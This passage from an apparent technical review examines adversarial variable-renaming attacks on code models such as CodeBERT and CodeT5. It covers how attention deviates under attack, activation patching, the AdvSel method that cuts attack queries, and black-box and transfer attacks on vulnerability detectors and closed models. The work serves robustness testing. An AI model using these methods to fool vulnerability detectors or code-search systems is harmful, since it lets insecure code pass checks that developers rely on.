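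But some growth would appear even without intensification, because the researchers sorted the mutations by the final answer, and groups sorted by how something ended usually differ more the closer they get to the end. For example, a counter could start at zero and move up one step for heads and down one for tails over 12 coin tosses. If this were repeated many times, the average counter for runs ending above zero would differ from the average for runs ending below zero by about 0.6 after the first toss and about 7 after the twelfth, even though no toss influences any other.

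The gap grows twelvefold in the coin example and a little more than ninefold in CodeT5. The coin example shows that a gap can grow this much without an amplifying mechanism. The similarity proves nothing about CodeT5, though, because AlignRate is not a running count and the model's layers are not independent tosses.

The kinds of words in the top five may also vary by layer. If early layers score brackets and keywords highest, both kinds of mutation will keep most of their top words there, because renaming attacks don't change brackets or keywords. If later layers score variable names highest, both kinds will lose more of their top words, and the difference between them could be larger. Listing the top words at each layer would show whether this happens.

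### What would show that early deviation causes the error

Because the model is deterministic and the rename changes only the input, the error must start with an early change. It is still unclear whether the shift in attention helps cause the error or merely accompanies it.

Answering it takes an intervention. Researchers use a method called activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. For CodeBERT, the experiment could go like this:

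1. Run the original program and store the attention weights and hidden states of every layer.
2. Run the adversarial example up to layer $l$, and overwrite some of its values with the stored ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the correct answer comes back.

If $m$ is the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, the effect of the patch is

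$$\text{recovery}_l = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{adversarial}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{adversarial}}}$$

With a margin of 2 for the original, −1 for the adversarial example and 1.4 after patching, recovery is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

Restoring only the hidden states at the renamed tokens shows how many layers the effect stays there before it spreads to the rest of the program. This test is more useful than restoring the hidden states of all tokens at one layer, which would give a recovery of 1 whichever layer was chosen, because CodeBERT's later layers depend only on those states.

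Restoring only the attention weights of the first few layers would test the claim about attention. If early deviation causes the error, the correct answer should return and the deviation in later layers should shrink. In both tests, the old and new names must split into the same number of tokens so that token positions match across the two runs.

The experiment also needs a comparison between layers. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies a different problem, the effect of system prompts on language models, describes patching the five layers that change most and the five that change least, then comparing how much the output changes. If patching layers with a large AlignRate gap changed the output no more than patching layers with a small one, the size of the gap would be a poor guide to a layer's causal effect.

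### Interventions on code models

The closest existing experiment is in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026). They asked four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the output of 45 short Python functions. They then changed a name or comment to contradict the code, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". The functions behaved as before, but the models' accuracy fell by 20 to 44 percentage points. In another version, they kept the names and changed the code.

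The experiments patched hidden states between the matching and contradictory versions, one token position and one layer at a time, in models with 28 or 32 layers.

| Position of the patch | Layer with the best recovery (median) | Best recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

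High recovery is almost guaranteed at the changed words and at the last token. The changed words are the only difference between the inputs, so restoring them early enough undoes everything, and the model produces its answer from the last token. The tokens in between are more informative. In half of the runs, at most one of them had a substantial effect, so the misleading information seems to pass through very few places to reach the answer.

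These results fit the idea that a misleading name acts early and that its effect then moves elsewhere. They don't show that attention moves the effect, because a hidden state combines the output of attention with everything else the layers have computed. The edits also differ from those of a renaming attack, because Abdelsalam and colleagues chose words that contradict the code, whereas an attack may succeed with a name that suits the program.

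In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) used edits closer to an attack. They renamed variables and types and removed type annotations until the code model StarCoderBase mispredicted a variable's type. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`.

They then averaged the difference between the hidden states of the original and edited programs at the last token, and added this average to the hidden states of other edited programs. For programs with renamed types, this corrected 90% of the smaller model's mistakes in Python and 75% in TypeScript. It worked best in the middle and later layers. The renames could still have caused the mistakes in early layers, where a correction has little to act on because the last token's hidden state represents little besides that token.

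Later layers also stand out in work on misspelt instructions, such as "mmodulo" for "modulo". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, restored the hidden states of the whole prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the lost accuracy in code generation this recovered. The best layer was most often 28 or 30 in CodeLlama-7b and 17 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

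But restoring the whole prompt may work about equally well at many layers, for much the same reason as in CodeBERT. When layers tied, Liu and colleagues chose the one where the hidden states of the two prompts differed most. If ties were common, the late layers they chose partly reflect where the difference is largest, and an intervention is supposed to show more than that.

### Where a model separates vulnerable from safe code

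An attack may show up in different layers from those where the model decides whether code is vulnerable. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) studied that decision in Gemma-2-2b, a 26-layer general language model, without fine-tuning it. The study used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions and included no attacks. It is useful here because it measured differences and tested interventions in the same model.

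| Measurement | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|
| Length of the hidden-state vectors | 1–3 and the last layer |
| Number of active units | 6–15 |
| Replacing a layer's activations with their average | 11, then 7 and 10 |
| Adding the average activations of safe code to vulnerable code | 14 |

The vectors differ most in layer 2, where those for vulnerable code are much longer, while in layers 4 to 23 the two groups look alike. But adding the average safe vector in layers 0 to 9 changed fewer than 20% of the answers, compared with over 45% in layer 14, so vector length alone would have been a poor guide to which layers to intervene in.

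When Al Atiiq and colleagues replaced the activations of layer 11 with their average, the model's accuracy on vulnerable functions fell from 100% to 6%. Accuracy started at 100% because they tested only functions that the model had already classified correctly. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions it had classified correctly, the model had originally found only 35% of the vulnerable ones. They replaced activations only in layers 6, 7, 10 and 11, so other layers may matter as much.

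Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model works mainly by recognising safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and labels code vulnerable when it finds none. The five attention heads they rank highest all respond more strongly to safe code. If a head recognises safe patterns, disabling it should make the model label more code vulnerable. But when Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled one of the five, a head in layer 0, the model instead labelled 38.5% of the vulnerable functions safe. The head clearly affects the model's output, but perhaps not by recognising safe patterns.

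### Why image attacks seem to appear later

Attacks on image models leave little trace in the early layers. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats square patches of an image as tokens. They compared the hidden states of the token used for classification across 500 pairs of clean and altered images. The paired states stayed very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8 and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11.

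The attack's design encourages this pattern. The attacker adjusts an image until its final representation matches that of a chosen target image, and so seeks a large change at the end of the network and a small one at the start.

Small probing experiments on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, also suggest that the difference appears in later layers. When researchers altered a picture of a lemon until a classifier built on CLIP called it a tomato, a probe for the concept "sphere" switched on in layer 11, but the probes in layers 0 and 6 did not change. However, the early-layer probes worked less well on ordinary images, so they could have missed a change.

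The difference probably appears earlier in code models than in image models because a rename changes the input more abruptly. An image attack changes many pixels slightly, which moves each patch's initial vector slightly, and the effect has to build up over the layers. A rename replaces a token's vector with a different one before layer 1. This explanation is an inference, because Islam et al. and Sun et al. used different measures. It also explains only part of the result on code. It accounts for why any mutation deviates early from the original, but not for why successful mutations deviate more than failed ones, since failed mutations contain renames too.

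The comparisons also differ. Islam and colleagues compared altered images with clean ones and had no failed attacks to compare with the successful ones. They also relied heavily on the classification token, although they found that the patches changed little in the early layers too. In the experiments by Abdelsalam and colleagues, a misleading name had its greatest effect around layer 2 at the name itself, but only after layer 20 at the token that produces the answer. An attack on CodeBERT might therefore also seem to appear late if only the token used for classification were measured.

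## Using early layers to guide the search for adversarial code

Most of the names that renaming attacks try don't fool the model. When Sun and colleagues ran ALERT against CodeT5 on clone detection, it submitted an average of 2,122 mutations for each program it attacked and succeeded on only 16.75% of them. CodeT5 classifies about 3,900 of the 4,000 test pairs correctly, so attacking those 3,900 would take more than 8 million queries.

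A query is one full pass of a program through the model. Testers want many adversarial examples because retraining on them can make the model more robust, but larger models need more compute for each query. A tester who wastes fewer queries can attack more programs or try more names in each one.

Sun and colleagues built AdvSel to reduce the computation wasted on failed mutations. It relies on their finding that adversarial examples tend to disturb attention more than failed mutations do. An existing attack such as ALERT still generates the new names, and AdvSel discards the less promising half of the candidates before the model has finished processing them. AdvSel is a tool for testers, because it needs the original program.

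### How AdvSel ranks the candidates

Suppose the attack proposes 30 mutations in one round. AdvSel then works as follows:

1. Run all 30 through the first half of the model's layers (6 of 12 in CodeBERT) and store the hidden states.
2. Rank them by how far their attention has moved.
3. Rank them again by how far a probe's confidence in the correct class has fallen.
4. Merge the two rankings and keep the top 15.
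5. Run only those 15 through the remaining layers, starting from the stored states.
6. Stop or start the next round by the attack's usual rule.

For step 2, let $c$ be the vector of attention scores for the program at the start of the round and $c_j$ the vector for candidate $j$, both from layer 6. AdvSel computes the cosine similarity

$$\cos(c, c_j) = \frac{c \cdot c_j}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert c_j \rVert}$$

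and gives the best rank to the candidate with the lowest value. (The published pseudocode sorts by the negative of the cosine, which in ascending order would put the least changed candidate first, but the text is clear about the intention.) In the first round the comparison is with the original program. After that it is with the mutation that won the previous round.

The cosine uses every score instead of only the top five words, and it compares the scores position by position. A new name therefore does not automatically count as a lost word, as it may in AlignRate. However, the positions must line up, and a name that splits into more tokens shifts everything after it. Summing the scores of each word's tokens would solve this. Sun and colleagues do this for AlignRate but do not say whether they also do it for AdvSel.

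The probe in step 3 reads the hidden states from the feed-forward part of layer 6, which processes each token separately after attention has mixed them. Sun and colleagues train it to predict the correct class $y$, using only training programs that the full model classifies correctly. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probe's confidence in the correct class for the starting program $x$, candidate $m_j$ gets the score

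$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid m_j)$$

and the largest fall ranks first. This supplies the direction that a cosine lacks.

AdvSel merges the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, a formula that adds one fraction per ranking:

$$\text{score}(m_j) = \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\text{attention}}(m_j) + k} + \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\text{probe}}(m_j) + k}$$

The constant $k$ controls how much more a first place is worth than a second.

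Here are four invented candidates for renaming `buffer`. In the starting program, the attention scores for `buffer`, `offset` and `return` are (3, 2, 1), and the probe's confidence in the correct class is 0.90. We set $k$ to 1.

| New name | Attention scores | Cosine | Attention rank | Probe confidence | Fall | Probe rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `queue` | (2, 1, 3) | 0.79 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.83 |
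| `data` | (1, 2, 3) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 4 | 0.70 |
| `ring` | (2, 3, 1) | 0.93 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.58 |
| `buf` | (3, 2, 2) | 0.97 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.45 |

AdvSel would finish the forward pass for `queue` and `data` and drop the other two. `data` is an odd choice because it raised the probe's confidence in the correct class, while `ring` lowered it by 0.20. The formula favours extreme ranks, so among four candidates a first and a fourth place always score more in total than a second and a third, whatever the value of $k$. A mutation that shifts attention enough can be selected even if it doesn't lower the probe's confidence, although Sun and colleagues describe the probe as filtering out such mutations.

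### Savings in queries and savings in computation

Sun and colleagues added AdvSel to ALERT, WIR-Random and RNNS and attacked programs from the test sets. Besides CodeBERT and CodeT5, they used three code models of similar age (GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and PLBART). They also added a fourth task, deciding whether a comment matches the code it describes. The table shows the average change over the 20 combinations of model and task.

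| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | −0.70 points | −42.91% | −21.45% |
| WIR-Random | −0.67 points | −34.98% | −20.84% |
| RNNS | −0.62 points | −38.87% | −21.12% |

The success rate fell in 48 of the 60 settings and rose in nine. The decline was worst for defect prediction, where the rate fell in all 15 settings, by an average of 1.6 points.

Since AdvSel keeps half of the candidates in each round, it can't save much more than half of the queries unless it also shortens the search. On clone detection, it comes close to that limit with ALERT, saving between 48.4% and 49.1% of queries for all five models. Most of those searches fail, so they try every candidate they are given, and AdvSel removes half of the candidates. On defect prediction, where most attacks succeed, AdvSel saves between 32% and 40% of ALERT's queries. AdvSel probably can't skip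 the queries that ALERT and WIR-Random use to find the most influential variables before they try any names.

The query count leaves out the partial passes. With $C$ candidates, $M$ of them kept, $L$ layers in the model and $l$ layers used for ranking, one round takes

$$ML + (C-M)\,l = 15 \times 12 + 15 \times 6 = 270$$

layer computations, compared with $30 \times 12 = 360$ without AdvSel. Queries fall by 50%, but computation falls by only 25%.

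In other words, each rejected candidate saves a whole query but only half of a pass. The average saving in computation should therefore be about half of the saving in queries, which gives 21.5% for ALERT, 17.5% for WIR-Random and 19.4% for RNNS. These figures are close to the measured running times, so the time saving of about a fifth is believable and is the better guide for a tester who owns the hardware. (Models with a decoder can do better, because rejected candidates skip the decoder too. If CodeT5's decoder has as many layers as its encoder and each costs about the same, computation falls by 37.5%.)

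Some of the individual timings are harder to believe. For RNNS against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, queries fell by 38.38% and running time by 60.97%. Even if the rejected candidates had taken no time to check, fewer queries would have cut running time by only about 38%. The unit is also doubtful. Sun and colleagues give the times in seconds, but ALERT's 295 queries in 0.0437 seconds against CodeBERT on defect prediction would mean about 6,700 programs per second on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. The percentages could be right even if the unit is wrong.

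AdvSel also requires the tester to stop the model at layer 6, store its state and resume later. If the 15 survivors had to start again from layer 1, the total would be $30 \times 6 + 15 \times 12 = 360$, with no saving. When Sun and colleagues tried this, running time rose by 14% for CodeBERT and 27% for GraphCodeBERT. An interface that returned the layer 6 attention weights only with the finished answer would not help. Someone who can pause and resume a model usually has it running locally and could normally compute gradients too, so the "gray-box" setting is not far from full access.

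The benefit looks larger when queries are limited. With 300 queries per program, AdvSel improved success rates by an average of 4.71% to 55.09%. By 1,000 queries, most methods had levelled off. But 300 queries let AdvSel screen up to about 600 candidates, while the plain attack tests 300. On a 12-layer encoder, that comes to 5,400 layer computations for AdvSel and 3,600 for the plain attack. The comparison is appropriate for a tester limited by completed queries, but it overstates AdvSel's advantage if computing time is the limit.

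### What the attention ranking contributes

Sun and colleagues removed parts of AdvSel to see which matter, using CodeT5 as the target. The table shows success rates in per cent. "Random" keeps a random half of the candidates.

| Task | Attack | No filter | AdvSel | Probe only | Attention only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | ALERT | 85.64 | 85.14 | 85.33 | 84.71 | 82.06 |
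| | RNNS | 86.99 | 85.88 | 86.50 | 83.11 | 84.53 |
| | WIR-Random | 91.49 | 92.36 | 90.75 | 91.43 | 85.33 |
| Clone detection | ALERT | 16.75 | 16.60 | 16.65 | 16.96 | 16.18 |
| | RNNS | 38.49 | 38.10 | 35.58 | 38.04 | 31.74 |
| | WIR-Random | 25.08 | 24.79 | 20.33 | 23.83 | 14.63 |
| Defect prediction | ALERT | 82.35 | 80.85 | 79.05 | 80.45 | 77.73 |
| | RNNS | 93.35 | 92.50 | 91.53 | 92.21 | 88.55 |
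| | WIR-Random | 90.32 | 89.04 | 87.87 | 88.71 | 84.51 |
| Comment matching | ALERT | 47.24 | 46.48 | 45.71 | 45.52 | 45.52 |
| | RNNS | 66.29 | 66.10 | 66.10 | 64.76 | 62.48 |
| | WIR-Random | 44.19 | 44.76 | 45.90 | 44.00 | 39.81 |
| Average | | 64.02 | 63.55 | 62.61 | 62.81 | 59.42 |

Randomly discarding half of the candidates still preserves 93% of the unfiltered attack's success, probably because many programs have more than one name that works. The exception is WIR-Random on clone detection, where random selection cuts the success rate from 25.08% to 14.63%, while AdvSel barely lowers it.

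Ranking by attention alone beats random selection by 3.4 points on average, so attention clearly carries some information. Ranking by the probe alone beats random selection by 3.2 points, and combining the two beats it by only 4.1, so the two rankings mostly capture the same information. Adding attention to the probe gains 0.9 points, and over 60% of that gain comes from two settings, RNNS and WIR-Random on clone detection.

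Removing the attention ranking raises the success rate in four of the 12 settings, and removing the probe raises it in one. Sun and colleagues therefore call the effect of removing the probe more pronounced. Removing the probe does lower the success rate more often, but the average loss is slightly larger without the attention ranking. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. For example, ALERT gains 0.19 points on vulnerability detection without the attention ranking, which is about three functions out of 1,744. The attention ranking is still worth keeping if the probe is already in use, because both use the same partial pass.

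The comparison with random selection also favors AdvSel, because random selection needs no partial passes. For the same computation, random selection could keep 18 or 19 of the 30 candidates on CodeT5 (again assuming equal encoder and decoder layers). Sun and colleagues don't report this test. Linear interpolation between the results for 15 and 30 candidates gives an estimated average success rate of about 60.5%, roughly 3 points below AdvSel. The real gap is probably smaller, because going from 15 candidates to 19 should help more than going from 26 to 30.

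In another experiment, Sun and colleagues varied the layer at which AdvSel ranks the candidates, using CodeBERT on vulnerability detection. The last column is calculated with the cost formula.

| Ranking layer | ALERT | RNNS | WIR-Random | Layer computations per 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.86% | 69.87% | 54.48% | 225 |
| 6 | 50.61% | 70.74% | 56.35% | 270 |
| 9 | 50.15% | 70.10% | 56.47% | 315 |
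| No filter | 51.14% | 71.50% | 56.88% | 360 |

Layer 9 ranks candidates no better than layer 6, apart from a 0.12-point gain with WIR-Random, even though the gap in attention between adversarial examples and failed mutations mostly widens with depth. A wider average gap evidently doesn't always produce a better ranking. Layer 3 scores between 0.9 and 1.9 points lower than layer 6 but saves 37.5% of the computation instead of 25%, which some testers might prefer. The experiment changed the layer for the attention ranking and the probe together, so it can't show which of them needs the deeper layer.

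### The probe's accuracy of 91.23%

To justify the probe's design, Sun and colleagues compared several types of probe on CodeBERT's hidden states for vulnerability detection. The one they chose reached 91.23% accuracy, ahead of a convolutional network at 89.90%. The full CodeBERT model gets 63.76% on this task.

The probe, a small classifier applied to the sixth layer, scored 27 points higher than the complete model, probably because the two were tested on different data. If both had been tested on ordinary unseen functions, the probe would be a far better vulnerability detector than the complete model. Sun and colleagues trained the probe on programs that the model classifies correctly and measured its accuracy on "a validation set" that they do not describe further. If that set also contained only correctly classified programs, or came from the training data, high accuracy would be expected.

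On correctly classified programs, the correct class is by definition the class the model chooses. An accuracy of 91.23% would then mean that the probe agrees with the model's final answer in about nine cases out of ten. Suppose it agreed equally often on all test functions. In a two-class task it would be right when it agreed with a correct answer or disagreed with a wrong one, which gives

$$0.9123 \times 0.6376 + 0.0877 \times 0.3624 \approx 0.61$$

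or 61%, slightly below the full model. That would be perfectly plausible for a probe halfway through.

AdvSel depends on the probe agreeing with the model, since the aim is to predict when the model will go wrong. But agreement on unmodified programs is only indirect evidence, because the probe has to rank 30 near-identical mutations of one program, and it could classify clean programs well without ranking those mutations correctly. Sun and colleagues do not report how closely drops in the probe's confidence match drops in the full model's confidence across each program's mutations, which would be more informative.

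The paper is also unclear about the probe's architecture. It describes the probe as a two-layer linear classifier, but the discussion of the results calls it an MLP, a network with a non-linear step between its layers. The probe probably does have a non-linear step, because it beat the plain linear classifier. Two linear layers with nothing between them are equivalent to one, since $W_2(W_1h) = (W_2W_1)h$, so without that step the probe could express nothing that a plain linear classifier couldn't.

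### Comparison with gradients

The CARROT attack uses gradients to decide which edits to try. Sun and colleagues compared it with ALERT on defect prediction, with GraphCodeBERT as the target. They also built AdvSel into CARROT.

| Method | Success rate | Queries | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 95.59% | 293.47 | 0.0757 |
| CARROT with AdvSel | 94.77% | 172.89 | 0.0677 |
| ALERT | 95.56% | 329.31 | 0.0915 |
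| ALERT with AdvSel | 94.79% | 200.03 | 0.0748 |

ALERT with AdvSel uses about a third fewer queries than CARROT, but its running time is only 1% lower. All four methods succeed on about 95% of programs, so this setting is a poor test of which kind of guidance is better. Clone detection, where ALERT fools GraphCodeBERT on only 7.44% of programs, would have left more room for gradients to help.

Inside CARROT, AdvSel cut queries by 41.1% and running time by 10.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute the time saving to fewer gradient evaluations. However, they apply AdvSel after CARROT has already used gradients to produce its candidates, so it can't avoid the gradients for that round, which may be why the time saving is modest.

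### Attention as a guide to where to edit

AdvSel uses attention to judge edits an attack has already made. An older idea is to use attention to choose where to edit. *AACEGEN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that prioritises the code elements that receive the most attention and applies behaviour-preserving changes to them from a library, up to a fixed maximum. The paper reports that the attack outperformed three earlier ones on nine combinations of task and model, and presents attention as a way to reduce the high number of queries that earlier attacks needed.

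This use of attention doesn't require comparing a mutation with its original. It relies on replacing a heavily attended word to change the model's answer, which a high attention weight doesn't guarantee. WIR-Random measures influence directly, but needs one query per name.

*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently compares how well AaceGEN, CARROT, ALERT and CODA attack six vulnerability detectors, using code from each attack's developers. CODA borrows names and structures from other programs and uses no internal values. The comparison uses the BigVul and Devign datasets. Devign contains the FFmpeg and Qemu functions that Sun and colleagues also used. The last column gives the average without GraphCodeBERT, on which ALERT did far better than on any other model.

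| Attack | Main guidance | Average success rate | Without GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | Similar programs | 16.64% | 14.5% |
| ALERT | Model confidence | 16.09% | 10.1% |
| AaceGEN | Attention | 15.09% | 13.1% |
| CARROT | Gradients | 11.44% | 9.9% |

AaceGEN beat ALERT in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset but did worse on average because of its results on GraphCodeBERT. Attention did not give it a clear lead over attacks that don't use the model's internals. Gradients did not help CARROT either, and it came last. Jung and colleagues do not report how many queries each attack used, so their results can't test the claim that attention reduces the number of queries.

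The success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 22.22% of Devign functions in the experiments by Jung and colleagues and on 51.14% in those by Sun and colleagues. The rates differ partly because Jung and colleagues attacked only vulnerable functions, trying to make them look safe, and allowed five candidate names per token in each round instead of 30.

The paper's own attack, AdvCodeGen, uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to rewrite functions according to 19 rules, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It reached an average success rate of 51.18%. The choice of edits therefore seems to matter far more than the choice between attention and confidence, but one result makes this conclusion less certain. A single renaming step by GPT-4o-mini fooled CodeT5 on as many as 56.74% of BigVul functions, while ALERT, which searches through many renames,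 fooled it on 2.78%. GPT-4o-mini may have changed more than the names, such as the layout of the code, or ALERT may have run under poor conditions. Some rewrites also changed what the code does. In a check on 160 other programs, 11 no longer passed their tests after four rewriting steps.

Attention and gradients have also guided attacks on models that generate text or code. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) attacks a model whose internals are inaccessible. It trains an imitation model on the target's answers, then masks each token of a program in turn and uses the imitation model's attention scores to find the most sensitive tokens, which it edits. In the paper's example, the aim is to make the target summarize a program incorrectly. *Attribution guided Adversarial Code Prompt Generation for Code Completion Models* (2024) applies 14 kinds of code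 mutation, guided by attribution, to make completion models produce insecure code.

### Searches that use only the model's output

Sun and colleagues tested AdvSel on attacks from 2022 and 2023. Several newer attacks reduce the number of queries without using the model's internal signals, mainly by learning more from each output. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025) introduces ITGen, which is designed to make better use of failed attempts than earlier attacks did. A failed mutation still shows how far the model's confidence moved. ITGen uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next names to try.

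AdvSel never obtains the model's final confidence for the candidates it rejects, so it lacks information that a method like ITGen could use.

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, compared ITGen with other attacks on clone detection. These are averages over CodeBERT, CodeT5 and a third model, CodeGPT:

| Attack | Edits | Success rate |
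|---|---|---|
| Strike | Structure and names | 35.50% |
| CODA | Structure and names | 24.55% |
| ITGen | Names | 20.65% |
| ALERT | Names | 17.85% |
| BeamAttack | Names | 14.16% |

ITGen had a higher success rate than ALERT while using noticeably fewer queries and less time, whereas AdvSel usually has a slightly lower success rate in exchange for fewer queries. Duan and colleagues report query counts only on a normalised scale, and neither they nor Sun and colleagues tested AdvSel against ITGen, so the sizes of the two savings can't be compared directly. The ranking of attacks by query count also changes with the task. On vulnerability detection, ALERT used the fewest queries and CODA the most.

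(The vulnerability data in that study are uncertain. Duan and colleagues name the Juliet test suite, but the sizes of their training and test sets and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% match the FFmpeg and Qemu dataset exactly.)

Strike, Duan and colleagues' own attack, uses a language model to generate rewrites of individual blocks of code, then renames variables in the best version. Its query count includes only queries to the model under attack and omits calls to the language model, much as AdvSel's count omits the partial passes. The reported running time does include the language model calls, and on clone detection Strike was slower than ITGen and CODA but faster than ALERT.

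In *HogVul*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead improve many versions of a program together, using particle swarm optimisation. Each "particle" is one set of renames, and in every round it moves towards the best set it has found so far and the best set found by any particle. When the model's confidence stops falling, the search switches from changing names to changing the code's structure, or back again. They report an average improvement in success rate of 26.05% over earlier attacks on vulnerability detectors.

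Black-box searches can also attack models that AdvSel can't. *XOXO* (2025) describes GCGS, a search over combinations of behaviour-preserving edits that succeeded in 75.72% of attacks on average across five tasks and eleven models. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, commercial models that outsiders can't pause halfway through processing a program.

Someone testing a closed model can use internal signals from an open one. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked code search, where a model finds programs that match a written query. They used small open models such as CodeT5+ to choose new variable names that made an irrelevant program look like a good match. The edited programs also misled larger closed models, including Voyage-code-3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and reduced a standard measure of search quality by up to 77%. That measure is the average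 of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, so for a single query it drops from 1 to 0.5 when the correct program moves from first to second place.

AdvSel could be adapted in the same way, by using a small open model to screen the names and sending only those that pass to the larger closed model. The probe would then predict the small model's mistakes, so how much this saves would depend on how often the closed model makes the same ones. Sun and colleagues took both signals from the model under attack, so their results don't establish how well this would work.

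## Inputs the model gets wrong without an attack

If adversarial examples and natural errors produce similar attention and hidden states in a code model, a defender can use those signals to flag wrong answers, but not to tell whether an attack caused them.

Sun and colleagues attacked only correctly classified programs, so their data contain no natural errors and cannot show whether such errors produce the same attention signals as attacks. Adding natural errors would not be enough, because AlignRate compares a mutated program with its original, and a natural error has no original. Comparing natural errors with attacks requires a measure that works on a single program.

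None of the studies discussed here compares a code model's attention or hidden states on adversarial examples with those on natural errors. The evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from image models.

### Attention during ordinary mistakes

In *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, Gesi and Ahmed (2024) compared CodeBERT's attention weights on correct and incorrect predictions in a cloze test, where the model fills in a word hidden from a piece of Java code. When the model predicted correctly, its attention was higher on names, operators, modifiers such as `public`, method signatures, and `if` and `return` statements. Attention to Boolean values and `while` statements did not differ significantly.

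The p-values are very small, below $10^{-19}$ for names, but they come from a paired test. Correct and incorrect predictions concern different programs, so the pairs are presumably CodeBERT's 144 attention heads. If so, the result shows that average attention differs between correct and incorrect predictions in the same direction for most heads, but it does not show that attention could identify an individual wrong prediction.

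Gesi and Ahmed also grouped the test items by how much attention each kind of code received. The model was 84.62% accurate on items where the method signature received high attention and 74.83% accurate where it received low attention. These figures are hard to reconcile with the model's overall accuracy of 64.57%, which should lie between the two. The grouping leaves out ties, but they could explain the gap only if they were numerous and the model did unusually badly on them.

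Their last experiment is better evidence that attention matters. They fine-tuned CodeBERT with an extra penalty that pushed some attention heads towards the kinds of code listed above, and accuracy rose from 64.57% to 67.82%. The penalty changes all of the model's weights, so attention may not be the only reason for the gain. None of these experiments included attacked programs, so they don't show whether a malicious rename draws attention away from the same kinds of code.

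Other work on attention and poor performance is less relevant here. *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (2022) describes common patterns in cases where CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT do badly even on easy problems, but the tasks are writing documentation, refining code and translating it, not classification. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) reports that the attention of vulnerability detectors matched bug-related code better on datasets where the detectors performed better. Because this finding compares whole datasets, a defender can't use it to identify which answers are wrong.

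### What image detectors respond to

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCheck*, built a detector for attacks on image classifiers and then tried it on natural errors. It uses what they call the local gradient,

$$\mu_i(x) = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \varphi_i(x)}$$

where $\varphi_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ for image $x$, and $y^c$ is the model's confidence in the class it predicts. A large local gradient means that a small change in the layer's output would change the confidence a lot.

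The detector can be trained without attacks. For VGG19, an image classifier, Chen and colleagues trained the detector on 10 correctly classified images and 200 images to which they added random noise until VGG19 misclassified them. The detector then caught 98% to 100% of the adversarial examples from each of eight attacks.

The detector also caught up to 97% of misclassified images that did not come from those attacks, compared with around 70% for earlier detectors. The misclassified images were 500 training images that VGG19 got wrong and 500 that a testing tool had altered to imitate bad weather, so only the first group are strictly natural errors. Chen and colleagues found that the local gradients of both groups resembled those of adversarial examples, which is not surprising because they had trained the detector to separate right answers from wrong ones.

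A signal that flags both natural errors and adversarial examples can still differ enough between them to tell them apart. For example, if the local gradient were 0.001 for correct images, 0.5 for natural errors and 1 for adversarial examples, a cut-off of 0.1 would flag all the mistakes and a cut-off of 0.7 would flag only the attacks. Chen and colleagues compared the distributions in a plot for one model but did not train a detector to tell attacks from natural errors.

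The local gradient may mostly measure uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report local gradients up to a thousand times larger for adversarial examples than for correct images. They define confidence as the value before the softmax, where most images should have gradients of similar size because few layers remain. After the softmax, a gap that large would be normal. With two classes, the probability $p$ changes with the raw score at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$, a 2,500-fold difference. An image that receives noise only until the model errs probably ends up close to a tie between two classes. If the gradients were taken after the softmax, the detector may therefore have learned to flag near-ties.

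An older test gives some reason to think that attacks and natural errors do differ. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, flip an image from left to right and measure how much the model's output changes:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_c F_c(x)\,\ln\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$, and $t(x)$ is the flipped image. If flipping the image changes the probabilities of two classes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.88, 0.12), the score is 0.002. If it changes them to (0.4, 0.6), the score is 0.55. A high score suggests a wrong answer, whether or not anyone attacked the input.

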